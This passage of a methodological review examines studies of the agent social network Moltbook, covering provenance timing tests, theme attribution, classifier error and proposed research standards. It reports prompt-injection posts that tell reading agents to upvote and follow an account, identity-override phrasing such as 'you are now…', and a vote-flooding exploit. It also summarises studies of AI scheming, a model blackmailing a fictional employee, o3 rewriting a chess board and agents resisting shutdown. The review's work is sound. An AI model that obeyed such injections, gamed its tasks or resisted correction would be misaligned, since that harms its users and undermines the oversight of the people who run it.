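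Scripts can also be irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 100 of the most active agents, using both posts and comments, and 99 were above 0.7. These accounts were plainly automated. The most active one had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li's version of the measure leaves out comments, and the longer version also drops gaps of less than a second, so Li might classify some of these accounts differently. But a script that works in bursts with long pauses in between would still look human-influenced.

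An agent that posts at regular intervals does not necessarily choose its own subjects, because its owner can schedule a prompt that asks for a post about a particular product every four hours. At best, the method can detect orders that an owner gives at irregular times.

### Do other signs support the method?

In the first version, Li checked the timing classes against other possible signs of human involvement. X accounts with no followers owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li also scored posts for signs such as promotion and unnatural talk about being an AI. The correlation between these scores and regular posting was −0.17, so timing accounted for about 3% of the variation in the scores.

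In the longer version, Cramér's V fell to 0.04 for both owners and content, and chance could explain the association with content. Li had argued in the first version that if timing reflected only random variation, it would be unrelated to content or owners. By that standard, the new result counts against the method. Li instead concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence, and relies mainly on the closure for validation.

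The closure was useful because owners had to reconnect their agents after the token reset. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% of all classified agents. Li takes this as evidence that irregular agents had attentive owners who reconnected them quickly.

This comparison may be partly circular. An agent that posted before the closure and again just after it has a very long gap in its record, which may be why it is classed as irregular. An agent that joined later has no such gap. The longer version also repeats the 36.9% figure, but 54.8% of its own agents are irregular, so the contrast is smaller.

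The longer version also breaks the share of autonomous agents down by short periods. It was 9.2% just before the closure, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February, and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Li says the share jumped because heartbeat agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so returned before owners did. This contradicts both the claim that human-influenced agents came back first and the report that every token had to be replaced. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the later periods do not include the closure, so fewer regular agents look irregular. That would not explain the low figure before the closure, when many owners were probably still setting up and testing their agents.

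Even the length of the closure is uncertain. Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not 44. Elsewhere Li gives the start as 1 February, which would fit the 44-hour figure. Both versions include all of 2 February, yet *Autoreflection* quotes a post that S1nth made that day, and Li counts 101 comments that day by four very active accounts. Perhaps only some agents lost access. Hourly post counts from several datasets would help settle this, which matters for any study that uses the closure as an experiment.

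### The origins of six viral themes

Li's most widely reported conclusion is that humans were behind the themes that made Moltbook famous. Li bases this on the timing of the first account to post on each theme and on how common the theme was before and after the closure.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share before | Share after | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5 |
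| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9 |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2 |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | – | – | 2.5 |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| Secret language | Too few posts | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6 |

Li counts none of the agents that started a theme as autonomous, and treats this as support for the timing method. But only four of those six agents had enough posts to classify. If 26.5% of agents are autonomous, as in the first version, there is a 29% chance that four randomly chosen agents would include no autonomous ones. If 15.3% are, as in the longer version, the chance is 51%.

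One of these authors was probably Dominus, an agent that *Autoreflection* studied in detail. The first post about consciousness discussed error correction in several fields, and Dominus wrote an early post called "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No human could have typed it that quickly, so software was posting for this supposedly human-influenced account.

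Timing like this rules out a person typing each comment, but an owner could have told the agent to reply to 20 threads about consciousness and left it to write the replies. *Autoreflection* therefore goes too far in concluding that the timing rules out human puppeteering. The agent eudaemon_0 also posted long comments less than a thousandth of a second apart, yet it regularly promoted its owner's app.

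We can also infer little about who kept a theme going from how it began. Li found 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and the timing of the agent that wrote first is evidence about only one of them. Other agents may have picked up the subject from the feed, and models may turn to it even without seeing it there.

The declines after the closure are more informative, because they concern all posts on a theme. Li argues that these themes needed continued human effort, which the token reset interrupted. But a theme's share also depends on how much is posted about other subjects. In the first version, whose data end on 5 February, posts about secret languages were slightly more common after the closure than before it. With five more days of data, their share instead fell by a factor of 1.6, and the fall in hostile posts grew from a factor of 3 to a factor of 7. Token-minting commands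 flooded the site on 9 February, one of the added days, which probably reduced the share of every other subject.

The measured decline in cryptocurrency content seems to come only from the search terms. Li searched for words such as "crypto" and "memecoin", so the search could miss minting commands that don't contain them.

Hostility to humans fell much more than the other themes, so dilution is unlikely to be the whole reason. Owners may have stopped asking for such posts, or their agents may never have returned. Agents that were copying a popular theme could also have stopped without any human involvement.

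Li's rule for attributing themes to humans also changed. The first version counted a theme as human-seeded if its first author was irregular, which was true of three of the six themes. The longer version also counts a theme if it fell by more than half, which adds the theme of hostility to humans. "My human" also fell by more than half, but Li attributes it to Moltbook's suggestions.

Li also used the average length of posts and comments to estimate how quickly human influence fades within a discussion. In threads that irregular agents started, the first post averaged 119 words, direct comments 65, and replies to comments 16. Li interprets this drop as human influence halving in less than one level of replies. But replies tend to be shorter than posts in most forums, and a short reply can still follow the owner's idea closely.

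Another result reversed when Li added data. In the first version, threads started by autonomous agents averaged more comments than threads started by human-influenced agents (24.8 versus 21.8). In the longer version, they averaged fewer (14.7 versus 24.3).

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

It is easier to show that a few accounts flooded a platform than to show where a theme came from. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote nearly a third of the comments in Li's dataset up to 5 February, and they posted most of these on that day. Their share fell to 0.5% over the next five days.

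Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Short gaps alone are weak evidence, because unrelated scripts that watch for new posts would also comment within seconds of each other. The accounts' comments were also more varied than those of ordinary agents, which Li acknowledges does not fit a single operator well. The strongest evidence is that commenting by all four accounts surged on the same day and then nearly stopped. A single operator is the most likely explanation, though Moltbook may have stopped several unrelated scripts at once.

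The same accounts affect a well-known finding about votes. *Agents in the Wild* reports that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored an average of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts, and concludes that the platform rewards such content. EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote three of the four highest-scoring attack posts, and those three posts have about two million points in total. The study counts 15,915 attacks in posts and comments together, so there were at most that many attack posts, and these three hold at least 41% of all their points.

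Those votes may not be genuine. Another post in the same dataset contained working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. If whoever ran the three accounts used similar code, much of the apparent reward for attacks came from one person rather than thousands of agents.

### The time of day

*Agents in the Wild* infers that people run most agents interactively, since activity peaks during business hours and agents don't sleep. But an unprompted agent also follows its owner's daily schedule if it runs on a laptop that is off at night, or if the owner has limited its active hours in OpenClaw's settings.

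The weaker daily rise that Gautam and colleagues found occurs between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC, which covers most of the European working day but is midnight to 9 a.m. in New York. The quietest hour has 3.45% of posts, so up to 83% of posts (24 × 3.45%) could be spread evenly over the day, with only the remaining 17% following a daily rhythm. Owners could still have ordered more than 17% of posts, because orders from different time zones would partly even out.

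Individual agents have much stronger rhythms. *Let There Be Claws* examined 20 of the most active agents, and none spread its activity evenly over the day. Several were active mainly within windows of two to six hours. Their active hours also differed considerably, as they would if each agent depended on its owner's schedule or location. However, a script that ran an agent for only a day or two could produce the same patterns, so they do not show that owners requested the posts.

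### Is provenance measurable?

The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies online manipulation, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. Li reports that it found it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether posts should be attributed to humans or AI, because humans could influence them in several ways that the site could not prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also describes identities as ambiguous, because of weak verification and poor handling of login keys. Li objects that the NCRI treated the difficulty of attribution as a conclusion, and argues that the right signals can separate human influence from autonomous behaviour.

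The institute is right about single posts from the first days. According to Wiz, anyone who found the flaw in Moltbook's database could edit any post until 00:44 UTC on 1 February, so even the text may not be what the account originally published. Li may still be right about large groups of agents, since a measure that is often wrong about individuals can give a good estimate for a group. But researchers need to know how often it is wrong.

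Studies of bots on Twitter had the same problem in reverse, because they were looking for software among humans. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detection tool catches 90% of the bots but also flags 5% of the humans. It will flag 450 bots and 475 humans, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people, and the apparent number of bots nearly doubles. *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested a popular tool called Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. Botometer misclassified both humans and bots, and its scores varied over time.

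A similar calculation shows how much Li's result depends on unknown error rates. Suppose the method correctly flags 90% of the agents whose owners prompt them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of unprompted agents, then the 54.8% it counts as human-influenced implies a true share of 56%. If it wrongly flags 40%, the true share is only 30%. Li cannot estimate either rate because it has no set of agents known to be prompted or unprompted.

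A better timing test would use the clock times of posts instead of the gaps between them. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes should post at about the same points in each half-hour, for example at 10:12, 11:42 and 15:12, even if it skips most visits. Posts ordered by an owner would come at any minute. The chance that ten posts made at random times would all fall within the same five-minute part of the half-hour is about one in a million. Nights offline would not affect the test as long as the timer kept its rhythm. Restarts could shift that rhythm, so the researcher would have to look for it separately in each stretch of activity. The test could also identify individual posts that do not fit an agent's schedule, though some of these would be replies to mentions. It would not detect orders that an owner had put on the schedule.

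Researchers can measure the error rates directly by running their own agents on Moltbook. They could leave some agents to their heartbeats, prompt others to post at irregular times, and log every prompt. Applying both timing tests to these agents would show how often each test misclassifies an unprompted agent as prompted. The trial should include agents on laptops as well as on always-on servers, because interruptions are one of the main reasons an unprompted agent can look human-directed.

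## What can an agent's public posts show about its dispositions?

A researcher who had every post from Moltbook's history, and knew which ones owners had told their agents to write, would have no sampling error but would still have only text from a single site. Whether that text is enough evidence about the agents depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### Four claims of increasing strength

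For example, a researcher studying warnings about malicious skills could make any of these claims. Each needs evidence that the one above it does not.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An agent gave such a warning at least once | One authentic post, plus a log of the prompt if the claim is that nobody asked for the warning |
| Agents often give such warnings on Moltbook | A count from a representative sample, using a classifier with known error rates |
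| This model tends to give such warnings | Many runs of a known model with different personas, instructions and feeds, and something to compare it with |
| This model would give such warnings elsewhere | Observations or tests of the same model in the other setting |

A perfect archive would settle only the two claims about what happens on Moltbook. The site does not record which model each agent runs on, and models can behave very differently in the same situation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses an experiment in which language models played chess against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1.

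Predicting behaviour elsewhere is harder still, because a rate on any site mixes the model's tendencies with the situations that the site happens to provide:

rate = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …

Here p is the share of a site's situations that are of a given kind, and t is how often the model shows the behaviour in them. The model's disposition consists only of the t values. Suppose a model gives a warning in half of the discussions where someone shares a malicious skill, and in 1% of other discussions. If 2% of Moltbook's discussions involve a malicious skill, the model gives warnings in about 2% of all discussions there. In a security forum where 40% of discussions involve one, it would give warnings in about 21%, with the same disposition.

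Another model might give warnings in 2% of discussions, whatever their content. It would have the same overall warning rate on Moltbook but be a tenth as useful in the security forum. Researchers can tell the two models apart by reporting a separate rate for each kind of situation. To predict how a model would behave in the forum, they would still have to assume that it reacts to a malicious skill there as it does on Moltbook.

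### Do half of all posts show a desire for self-improvement?

*Moltbook Analysis* (one-2, 2026), an early safety analysis, inferred dispositions directly from the text of posts. It checked 1,000 of the 16,844 posts in a 31 January crawl for 48 traits relevant to AI safety. The most common trait was a desire for self-improvement, which appeared in 52.5% of the sample. The paper called this an early example of behaviour that might one day lead to takeoff.

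The 48 traits came from tests of language models that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. For each post and trait, a program asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, whether the text explicitly displayed the trait, and accepted only "yes" or "no". On the project's front page, the author credits a public repository for the posts but does not explain how the 1,000 were chosen. If they were chosen at random, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

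The choice of classifier mattered much more. When the author repeated the analysis with other language models, the results for several traits, including self-improvement, changed by roughly 20 to 30%. Even if those are relative changes, a 20% change in self-improvement's 52.5% is more than ten points. The ranking was more stable than the percentages, and self-improvement often stayed among the ten most common traits. On 11 February the author called the results "not interpretable" and wrote that a day spent building a set of test cases would have caught the problem. In March one-2 archived the project, citing Li's evidence of human influence on the site.

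A comparison with Jiang and colleagues' categories suggests that GPT-4.1 nano counted too many posts as expressing a desire for self-improvement. In their count, which covers the same days, posts about technology, agents' identity and project promotion add up to 33%. Even if all of these expressed such a desire, another fifth of the site's posts would have to come from categories such as greetings, general opinions and trading to reach the model's total. The classifier may have counted posts in which newcomers simply looked forward to learning from other agents.

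This kind of over-detection can make a rare trait look common. If the classifier flagged 90% of the posts that expressed the desire and half of all the others, a result of 52.5% would mean that only about 6% of posts expressed it. Reporting the most common of 48 traits makes the problem worse, because a trait that the classifier over-detects is more likely to rank first. The analysis also found that worrying traits often occurred together, but a classifier that tends to flag long or dramatic posts would produce that pattern for any list of traits.

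Even a perfect classifier would only find text about self-improvement. An agent might write such a post because its owner asked it to tidy up its memory files, because it is advertising a tool, or because the feed is full of similar posts. Saying that the agent desires self-improvement implies that it would also act on that desire, for example by working on its own tools when it could equally well do something else.

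The analysis also lacked a human comparison. People on programming forums often write about getting better at things, and GPT-4.1 nano might have found a desire for self-improvement in half of their posts too. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* calls the same omission the most important gap in its own evidence on identity claims. It suggests running the same classifier on a comparable part of Reddit, such as r/MachineLearning.

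### How measurement changes the answer

Prompt injection is text designed to make an AI that reads it follow the writer's instructions. Estimates of how common it is on Moltbook differ by a factor of about 80. Two come from overlapping teams. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covered the first four days, and a later study by Gautam and colleagues covered eleven weeks. The highest estimate comes from *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Keane (2026), a master's student.

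| Study | Period | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents in the Wild* | 9 days | Prompt injection as one of several kinds of attack | About 0.12% of posts and comments |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | Matches to 11 text patterns | 0.35% of posts |
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | Posts with embedded instructions for agents | 2.6% of posts |
| Keane | From February | Keywords in seven categories | 10.07% of posts and comments |

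The fall from 2.6% to 0.35% may overstate how much less hostile agents became to one another, because posts about cryptocurrency rose from 19.3% to 64.1% of all posts between the two datasets and diluted everything else. If none of the injection posts were about crypto, they made up 3.2% of non-crypto posts in the first dataset and 1.0% in the second, which is a threefold drop rather than a sevenfold one. One account, "thehackerman", also wrote 60 of the 506 injection posts in the first dataset.

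The rest of the gap could come from a real decline or from a change in the search patterns. Running the later study's 11 patterns on the January posts would help tell these apart. Gautam and colleagues have not formally tested how accurate their patterns are. The patterns include "POST /api" and "curl -X", so they could match a harmless bug report and might miss an injection written in ordinary English.

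Keane's definition is far broader. In an earlier version of that dataset, about two-thirds of the flagged items were attempts to give the reader a new identity, with phrases such as "you are now…", and a sixth were embedded marketing, which many researchers would call spam.

These rates don't measure how easily agents fall for an injection, because they count what agents wrote and not what readers did next. Thehackerman's posts told any agent reading them to upvote the post and follow an account called Hackerclaw, and a researcher could check whether that account gained followers at the time. Riegler and Gautam went well beyond their evidence when they described the 1.5 million registered agents, most of which had posted nothing, as a possible "dormant botnet" that injections could activate.

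The rates also don't show what models tend to write unprompted. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the most prolific manipulators "were instructed to have this behaviour".

Studies of harmful content disagree in a less obvious way.

| Study | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, to 31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
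| *When Agents Talk*, to 13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, to 9 March | – | – | – | 27.6% |

The first two totals are almost equal, but the studies differ on which of the two largest classes is more common, even though they define both in nearly the same words. Toxic posts outnumber manipulative ones in the earlier data but are outnumbered by more than three to one in the later data. Moltbook may have changed in two weeks, or the two classifiers may have separated the classes differently. *When Agents Talk* warns that its manipulative class may be too broad and that its labels do not establish intent.

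People also find these labels hard to apply. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently rated 100 posts. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for topics. Agreement on toxicity rose to 0.75 after they discussed the difficult cases and refined the rules. Another team could agree just as well under different rules and count a different number of toxic posts.

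Jiang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's labels against human ratings of 381 posts and found that 91.9% matched. This is weak evidence of its accuracy on malicious posts, because a random sample of 381 would contain only about five of them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' higher total of 27.6% includes comments, and toxic comments often appear under harmless posts. Ten Moltbook authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items, and without those items the total would fall to about 23%. Harmful content may therefore be common on Moltbook even though few agents are disposed to write it.

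Emotional tone is also hard to measure. Riegler and Gautam classed 66.6% of posts in the first four days as positive. Brach and colleagues, whose dataset includes those days, used a different program and found 19.5%. They also found that fear was the strongest emotion in 0.11% of posts, compared with 10.4% for curiosity. Yet *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear was the most common emotion in posts that were not neutral. Its data cover 23 days instead of 12, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from the classifiers.

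### Is it only role-play?

Even if the labels are accurate, one can still object that the agents are playing a part. In early February, Simon Willison pointed to the science fiction in models' training data, and The Economist pointed to the social media posts in it. An agent on a site that looks like Reddit may be reproducing both, so when it writes about its longing for freedom, it may be continuing a familiar story.

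Summerfield and colleagues raise a stronger version of this objection against laboratory research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare a language model to a skilled actor who can convincingly play a gangster or an autocrat. The character's willingness to betray friends is not evidence of what the actor wants or of what the actor will do after the play.

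Scott Alexander replies at Astral Codex Ten that the difference between acting and reality matters less if the act has real causes and real effects. He imagines someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that they recruit a horde, loot the bank and overthrow the mayor. At that point it hardly matters whether they are still in character. Similarly, a chatbot may be playing a helpful assistant, but someone who asks it for a pasta recipe gets one that works.

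The two positions are closer than they seem, because both judge a post by whether it predicts behaviour outside the performance. Summerfield and colleagues think a role is a poor guide to that behaviour, whereas Alexander thinks this has to be checked case by case. Alexander's example of an agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project suggests a test in which the owner tells the agent to make money and lets it choose between another crypto site and an online shop. If the complaint reflects a real disposition, the agent should choose the shop more often than it otherwise would.

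An agent that can reread its complaint about crypto may avoid crypto just to stay consistent with what it wrote. The post would then have changed the agent's behavior without revealing an existing aversion. To check for this, a researcher could also remove the complaint from the memory files of half the agents before offering them the choice to avoid crypto. If only the agents that still had the complaint avoided crypto, the post created the preference.

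An agent can carry out some kinds of behaviour just by posting. Brach and colleagues found text that looked like passwords, login keys and recovery phrases for crypto wallets in agents' public posts. If a key is genuine, the agent has leaked it, whatever role it was playing. Spam and attempted prompt injections are also acts regardless of the agent's role. Researchers can count these acts without interpreting motives, though they may need to check that a password is real.

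The role-play objection also applies to friendly posts. *Agents in the Wild* reports 21 pro-human posts for every anti-human one, but a reader who dismisses the hostile posts as fiction cannot treat the friendly ones as evidence of goodwill.

### The lesson from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute take their title from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers who raised the apes collected such moments and presented them as evidence of language, without asking how often they would occur by chance.

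The psychologist Herb Terrace was initially enthusiastic about ape language research and trained a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. When he later reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funding for the field collapsed.

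Observers can easily make similar mistakes with Moltbook. *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, for instance, presents a few posts as the "precursor behaviors" that safety researchers had predicted. One is a joke-like test that asks readers to prove they are not human by clicking 10,000 times in a second. The article also finds an underlying desire for autonomy in a post that at first seemed merely pleasant. It chooses a few striking examples and reads a hidden meaning into them, as the ape researchers did with "water bird". Owners and Moltbook's instruction files can also prompt behaviour that an observer later takes for spontaneous, as Nim's trainers did.

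Summerfield and colleagues mainly criticize controlled experiments, which can fail in the same way. In a well-known study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee to protect its goal, but the researchers had designed the story to rule out other solutions and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows a capability, since the model can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of propensity, the tendency to do so when nobody has arranged the situation. Other experiments give a model two conflicting orders, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story about recommending desserts. If the model wavers as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is not a sign of self-preservation.

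The comparison with apes is limited because Terrace was testing whether an ability existed at all, whereas language models clearly can write deceptive messages. Also, if a behaviour could cause serious harm, one authentic case may justify precautions long before anyone knows how common it is. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming could become a serious risk, but criticise the evidence available in mid-2025. They ask researchers to report how often the behaviour occurs, and under what circumstances, alongside each striking example.

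### A control group that changed the conclusion

The fine-tuning experiment by Brach and colleagues shows how much a comparison can matter. To find out whether Moltbook's posts would harm future language models trained on them, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct further on about 232,000 posts. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They also asked it open-ended questions, and another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rated its answers for alignment from 1 (worst) to 100.

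The control run repeated the training with the same number of samples from Reddit. Before any extra training, the model answered 36.6% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly and scored 93.1 for alignment.

| Amount of training | Correct answers after Moltbook | Correct answers after Reddit | Alignment after Moltbook | Alignment after Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
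| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Training on Moltbook's posts halves a model's truthfulness, but human posts from Reddit cause about 85% of the same decline at the highest level of training, and slightly more harm than Moltbook's at the lowest. Without the Reddit results, the whole decline could be mistaken for an effect of AI authorship. The lowest alignment score also comes from Reddit. Brach and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's posts are no more dangerous as training data than other unfiltered social media, apart from rarer risks such as leaked passwords.

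The experiment cannot show that the two sources are equally harmful in general. It used a single base model, and the margins of error on the medium alignment scores are 15 points or more. Several of the TruthfulQA scores are close to what random guessing would give, which leaves little room for a difference between the sources to show. Brach and colleagues attribute the decline to social media text, but they would need a third dataset, such as encyclopedia articles, to rule out that further training on any raw text causes the same decline.

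Figures for toxic content are also easier to interpret alongside a human baseline. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, found that discussions on Moltbook were more positive and less toxic than human discussions on Reddit. A site with a quarter of its content classed as harmful may therefore still be less toxic than the human forums it is compared with.

### Other ways to observe AI agents

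Moltbook is one of several sources of evidence about what AI systems do outside a laboratory, and each has its own selection problem.

| Source | What researchers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook posts | The text and its time | Unknown models and prompts |
| A company's sample of private conversations | The model and the full exchange | Users choose the subjects, and outsiders cannot check the data |
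| Collections of incidents | Details of striking cases | Nobody counts the ordinary cases |
| Controlled tests | The model, the prompt and the alternatives | The situation is artificial |

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model to identify the values Claude expressed in private conversations with users. Because the researchers knew which model was speaking and could sample at random, they could estimate how often it expressed a value in ordinary use. Votes and other agents' posts also couldn't influence what Claude said. But a model may echo the person it is talking to, and helping someone write a letter gives it few chances to show what it would do with free time and access to a server. Such a sample supports conclusions about Claude as a chat assistant better than conclusions about Claude as an agent.

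Collections of incidents are best for showing that something has happened. *moltbook data repository* describes a plan to use agents' posts to catalogue cases of resisting shutdown or acquiring resources. It also warns that models invented many, perhaps most, of the stories on the site. The posts would need to be checked against the agents' logs before the catalogue could count as a record of events. Even then, it could not show how often these behaviours occur, because nobody reports the shutdowns that went smoothly.

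In September 2026, messages that agents had left for one another on public wikis came to light. These messages had no votes or intended human audience to distort them. However, volunteers found further examples by searching for telltale names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, so messages without those terms are probably missing from the sample.

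Controlled tests are the only source in the table that can show what caused a behaviour, since researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. However, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, but they add that this does not prove that a model recognises a test while taking one.

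Results are more convincing when sources with different weaknesses agree. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated discussions in which AI agents replied to real Reddit threads, some with no persona and some with personas based on Reddit users. Both groups were more positive and less toxic than the human users, as are agents on Moltbook. The simulated agents were not given Moltbook's instructions to be friendly, so those instructions cannot fully explain the mild tone. Current models plausibly tend toward such a tone in general, at least when nobody asks them to be hostile.

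The range of ideas depended more on the setup. On a scale where higher values mean more similar comments, agents without personas scored 0.541, agents with personas 0.458 and people 0.225. Personas closed about a quarter of the gap between agents and people. Owners on Moltbook write the personas, so the variety of opinion there partly reflects the owners' choices, and a researcher could not use it to estimate how varied the models' own views are.

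## What standards should a study of agents' posts meet?

Researchers who study people through social media have faced many of these problems for years. Several of their standards also suit Moltbook, but others depend on each account belonging to one person and on the site not writing its users' instructions.

### Standards for human social media

Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, compared Twitter to the fruit fly. Biologists study fruit flies because they breed quickly and survive easily in a laboratory, but a species that thrives anywhere is a poor guide to how others respond to their environment. Social media researchers had settled on Twitter because its data was easy to get, and almost half of the 72 full papers at a leading conference in 2013 relied mainly or entirely on Twitter data. A more representative sample of Twitter users would not have made the findings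 apply to other platforms, because the site's features influence how people behave there. Moltbook now has a similar place in research on groups of agents because its data is also easy to get.

Tufekci also warned against selecting cases by the outcome under study. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey, use of the main hashtags rose sharply on 30 May and had dropped off by 3 June. The protests continued, and people still tweeted about little else, but they no longer needed a hashtag to make the topic clear. Tufekci advised following the users rather than the hashtag. Someone who tracks Crustafarianism on Moltbook by searching for the word could likewise mistake a drop in its use for a drop in discussion of the subject. Following the agents that once used the word would show whether they still discuss it under another name or without naming it.

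A third problem is the missing denominator. A count of likes means little if nobody knows how many people saw the post and did nothing. Tufekci suggested asking companies for such figures, examining small random subsamples closely, and combining social media data with surveys and interviews.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts a framework that survey researchers use to classify errors. It distinguishes measurement errors, where the recorded data do not capture what the researcher wants to measure, from representation errors, where the people observed differ from the target population. Both can occur at several steps of a study.

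| Step | What can go wrong | Example on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the concept | The posts reflect something else | A post about self-improvement need not show a desire for it |
| Choosing a platform | The site influences its users, who also differ from the target population | The checklist tells agents to comment |
| Collecting data | Searches or access limits miss posts | The API returns only 100 comments at a time |
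| Cleaning and labelling | Filters remove the wrong items, or classifiers mislabel them | A keyword filter overlooks spam |
| Analysing | An average hides differences between groups | A few prolific agents dominate the result |

Twitter no longer dominates social media research, but the problem of representation remains. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) reviews twenty editions of the conference whose papers Tufekci counted and concludes that researchers with large datasets still have to specify whose behaviour they observe.

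### Where these standards fail for agents

Sen and colleagues treat an account as a stand-in for a person, or sometimes a group, and note that researchers may have to filter out bots. On Moltbook, researchers want to study the bots and have to identify the posts that humans wrote or told agents to write. They also can't assume that different accounts have different owners. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, a security researcher showed that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* mentions online reports of agents creating further agents that could pass Moltbook's ownership check. If these reports are right, even a count of verified owners may be too high.

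The human framework allows for a platform's influence, such as the effect of Twitter's 280-character limit on how people write. Unlike that limit, Moltbook's files contain instructions on what to do next, and agents download the checklist again at every visit. One of the three files, rules.md, first appeared while Zerhoudi and colleagues were collecting data, so a researcher who describes the site's rules only once may be describing rules that applied to only some of the posts.

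Weighting by population is also harder for agents than for people. Survey researchers can compare their respondents with a census and give more weight to underrepresented groups. There is no census of AI agents, and Moltbook does not show which model an agent runs on. Even for people, Sen and colleagues found no comprehensive study of which weighting methods work for social media data. They cite a comparison of tweets about the US president with an opinion survey, where the two still disagreed after researchers weighted the survey to match Twitter's demographics.

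### Nine standards

The following list is a proposal, not an established code. The last column shows which standards come from existing work and which are new.

| | Standard | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the claim and the target population | Sen and colleagues |
| 2 | Publish coverage | Adapted from Tufekci and Sen and colleagues |
| 3 | Report a random sample of posts beside the top-ranked ones | Adapted from Tufekci |
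| 4 | Count owners as well as accounts | New |
| 5 | Label provenance, with its uncertainty | New |
| 6 | Record the instruction version and, where known, the model | New |
| 7 | Validate classifiers by hand | Sen and colleagues |
| 8 | Compare with human text | *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* and Brach and colleagues |
| 9 | Share data without leaked credentials | Brach and colleagues |

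A study should say whether it is claiming that a behaviour occurred, is common on Moltbook, reflects a model's tendency, or would also appear when the model is used elsewhere. *Let There Be Claws* presents its results as a description of the site's observable active core and avoids claims about provenance, belief or intent. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* introduces Moltbook as a network where "agents interact without human intervention", although nobody has established that they do.

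**2. Coverage.** Researchers should report coverage separately for posts and comments, and for unusually busy days. Gautam and colleagues do this for the Observatory's archive, although their figure for 9 February is doubtful. Researchers should also report failed requests. *Let There Be Claws* reports that requests for the comments on 18,553 posts failed for 1,006 of them because of deletions or temporary faults.

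**3. The study should use a random sample.** A random sample of 400 posts is small enough to read in full, and for a trait found in 10% of posts, its margin of error is about three percentage points. Also reporting how common the trait is among the 400 most upvoted posts would show how much selecting by rank changes the estimate.

**4. Owners.** A study should report how many owners its agents have and how many agents the largest owner runs, since agents with the same owner are not independent observations. This can conflict with owners' privacy. Gautam and colleagues withhold the list of which agents follow each other, partly because it might reveal which agents share an owner. Yet their archive includes a field for each owner's X handle. Replacing each handle with a random code would let researchers group agents by owner without naming anyone.

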